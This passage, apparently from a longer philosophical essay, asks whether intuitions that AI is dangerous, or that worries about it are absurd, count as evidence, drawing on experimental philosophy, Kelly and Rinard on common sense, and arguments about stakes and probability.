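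The feeling of absurdity is harder to assess. In *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, the writer Scott Alexander considers a man who refuses to think about evolution because he finds it absurd that monkeys could turn into humans. Alexander thinks the man is doing something wrong, but people cannot investigate every absurd claim they hear. *Against the weirdness heuristic* objects to rejecting predictions about AI merely because they are weird, and cites gadgets that its author imagined as a child and later saw in shops. Such examples prove little, because people remember the strange ideas that came true and forget the rest.

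A fairer test would use every prediction in a collection from, say, 1900. People who do not know the outcomes would rate how absurd each prediction sounds, and researchers would then compare how often the absurd and the sensible ones came true. If 2% of the absurd predictions and 30% of the sensible ones came true, the feeling of absurdity would be a useful guide, but it would not justify giving an absurd prediction only a one-in-a-million chance.

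Sceptics in the eight-week debate began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which is relevant evidence. They might also find extinction unthinkable because every day of their lives has passed without it. No experiment seems to have separated the effect of being used to normal life from the effect of that evidence.

Researchers have tested the suspected causes of the danger intuition more than those of the dismissal intuition, and most of the effects they found were small. Few people have looked for distortions in the dismissal intuition, so these results don't show that it is less distorted. There is also no basis for discounting the danger intuition less. For now, anyone who treats one of the two as much stronger evidence than the other is guessing.

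### The reply that the challenge undermines itself

The restrictionists' rule against using unstable intuitions as evidence may itself rest on an intuition. Bach includes this worry among the main criticisms of experimental philosophy, and Horvath considers the dispute unresolved.

Restrictionists can answer that people learn the rule from experience. Someone who gets a different weight each time they step on a bathroom scale stops trusting the scale, and later measurements show they were right. Restrictionists challenge only intuitions about unusual cases, so they can rely on ordinary judgments like this one.

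Challengers can also defend the rule against relying on unstable intuitions by using their opponents' own standard of evidence. If someone treats whatever seems true as evidence, and this rule seems true to them, they have evidence for the rule. That person could reply that their intuitions about AI deserve more trust than their intuitions about evidence, but they would have to explain why, given that they have had far more practice judging whether sources of information are reliable than judging AI.

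The arithmetic above requires only the standard way of updating odds and the fact that an irrelevant factor can produce an intuition whether or not the claim is true. So even if restrictionists are wrong to forbid the use of unstable intuitions, people should still be less confident in those intuitions.

But if the reply succeeds completely, it answers the challenge to every intuition that restrictionists questioned, including both intuitions about AI. Someone who uses it to defend the danger intuition also defends the dismissal intuition, so they need another reason to prefer their own.

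### The appeal to common sense

Philosophers have often argued for conclusions that contradict common sense, for example that there are no tables. Kelly defends people who reject these arguments out of hand. The more credible a claim is, the less credible it is that an argument against it is sound. If we know that there are tables, that fact is part of our evidence, and ignoring it would be as unreasonable as a detective ignoring a clue. The restrictionist challenge is itself a philosophical argument, so someone with a strong intuition about AI might dismiss it in the same way.

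But Kelly's defence covers only what people know, and he says that "mere prejudices are not knowledge". He admits that a prejudiced person may feel exactly as if they know. In one of his examples, letters for a man called Frederick Jacobs arrive at Kelly's house, which suggests that Jacobs lives there. Kelly can reasonably ignore this evidence because he still knows who lives in his house. In another, someone who has tossed a coin many times and knows that it is fair should not ignore a later run of heads, because if the run is long enough, they no longer know that the coin is fair.

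The householder can see who lives with him, but nobody on either side of the AI debate has seen what a system far more capable than any human would do.

Kelly also distinguishes beliefs that seem obvious only in some times and places from a "Hard Core" that does not vary, such as the belief that many people have lived on the earth. The philosopher David Papineau gives examples of the first kind in *The tyranny of common sense* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2006), where he notes that it once seemed absolutely obvious that the heavens revolve around the earth and that the heart is the seat of the soul. The two intuitions about AI are not part of the Hard Core, since many people today reject each of them.

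The belief in tables also has unusually wide support. Denying that ordinary objects exist contradicts countless beliefs that people acquired in different ways, far more than denying that superintelligence would be dangerous does. People's pension savings and plans for their grandchildren don't give the dismissal intuition independent support, because they all assume that humanity will survive. Kelly makes a similar point about banknotes: a theory that there are no twenty-dollar bills does not become less credible because it also denies that there are ten-dollar bills.

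Susanna Rinard argues in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* that even the hard core is not automatically safe. Kelly thinks science can overturn common sense more easily than philosophy can, because scientists can make surprising predictions and check them. Rinard replies that scientific arguments need philosophical premises too. According to special relativity, whether two events happen at the same time depends on the frame of reference. A rival theory makes the same predictions but keeps the common-sense view that it does not. Most scientists prefer relativity because it is simpler. They therefore trust a philosophical premise, that simpler theories are better, more than they trust common sense.

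Rinard also describes someone who thinks that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after several heads. This person has made many such judgments, all of which conflict with the principle that each toss is independent. After thinking about the principle, the person should keep it and give up all the judgments. A judgment that seemed obvious at first can reasonably come to seem mistaken.

In *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, Frances tries to prove that some common-sense claim must be false. It seems obvious that nobody with less than one cent is rich, and that one more cent never makes a person rich. But applying the second claim enough times implies that nobody with less than a trillion dollars is rich, which seems obviously false. *Against Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense* (2021) disputes Frances's case. Whoever is right, claims can each seem obvious and still be inconsistent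 when taken together.

People on either side of the AI debate do not need to settle whether Kelly or Rinard is right. On Rinard's view, no belief is safe merely because it is common sense, and on Kelly's, they first have to show that they know what they claim to know. Kelly's account of science also applies to AI, because claims about AI lead to predictions. Someone who gives a claim a 1% chance should raise that to about 50% after an observation that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who treats the claim as certainly false would explain the observation away.

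### The reply from the stakes

Some people who worry about AI say they don't need a reliable intuition. *Simple argument that AI poses danger* argues that AI will probably change life on earth faster than anything before it, that rapid change is hard to steer, and that the result could therefore be very bad for humanity. It treats this argument as sufficient and debate about the precise probability as a distraction. One participant in the online discussion *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* says that nearly everyone who worries about extinction believes AI could escape human control, and that only the more pessimistic add that the probability is unacceptably high.

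This reply gives up the fixed premise, since a person can think that AI might escape control without being certain of anything. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that the sceptics are right to put the risk of extinction at 0.1%, and a 10% chance that the right figure is 5%. Their overall estimate should be about 0.6%, nearly six times the sceptics' figure. To treat the risk as negligible, a person has to be very sure that the higher estimates are wrong, and the dismissal intuition cannot make them that sure. The restrictionist challenge therefore weakens the case for inaction more than the case for cheap precautions.

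The mere possibility of extinction is still not enough to justify costly measures. Suppose a policy would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. With eight billion people alive, it would save eight million lives on average if the risk is 1%, but only about 27 if the risk is 1 in 30 million. A costly policy might also do harm, for instance by delaying medical treatments that AI would have helped develop. Comparing these effects requires at least a rough probability of extinction, and evidence for it.

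People may not need to agree about extinction to support less demanding policies. Engagious found that participants in the first round of its focus groups supported all six policies it described, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. The policies included government testing, compulsory incident reporting and a way to switch AI off in a crisis. The groups were not a representative sample, but their answers suggest that someone can support such measures because of harms that are already visible.

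### What restrictionists would still allow

An intuition can prompt a question even if it is poor evidence for the answer, so restrictionists do not ask people to ignore their reactions. Someone alarmed by Soares's razor crabs can ask what alarmed them. If it was the claws, the reaction has little to do with AI. If it was the scientists' failure to understand what they had bred, the person can find out how well AI developers understand their models. Someone who finds extinction by AI absurd can likewise ask which step of the argument seems wrong and look for evidence about that step.

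Restrictionists would also let people use a judgment as evidence once they had shown that irrelevant factors do not sway it. To test this, a person could estimate the danger as a percentage and as "1 in X", with and without examples of rare events, and after reading both sides' arguments in either order. They may remember their first answer and repeat it, so experimenters can give different versions to different people instead.

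The answers can differ, as long as they would all support the same decision. If someone's estimates range from 2% to 10% depending on the wording, they have good reason to support inexpensive safety tests whichever wording is used. But if the estimates range from 2% to 1 in 30 million, they cannot base a decision on them until they find out which wording to trust. AI researchers' medians are fairly steady, which meets part of this requirement, but only for answers in percentages.

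A judgment that passes every such test can still be wrong. It is therefore evidence with its own likelihood ratio, and a strong enough argument can outweigh it.
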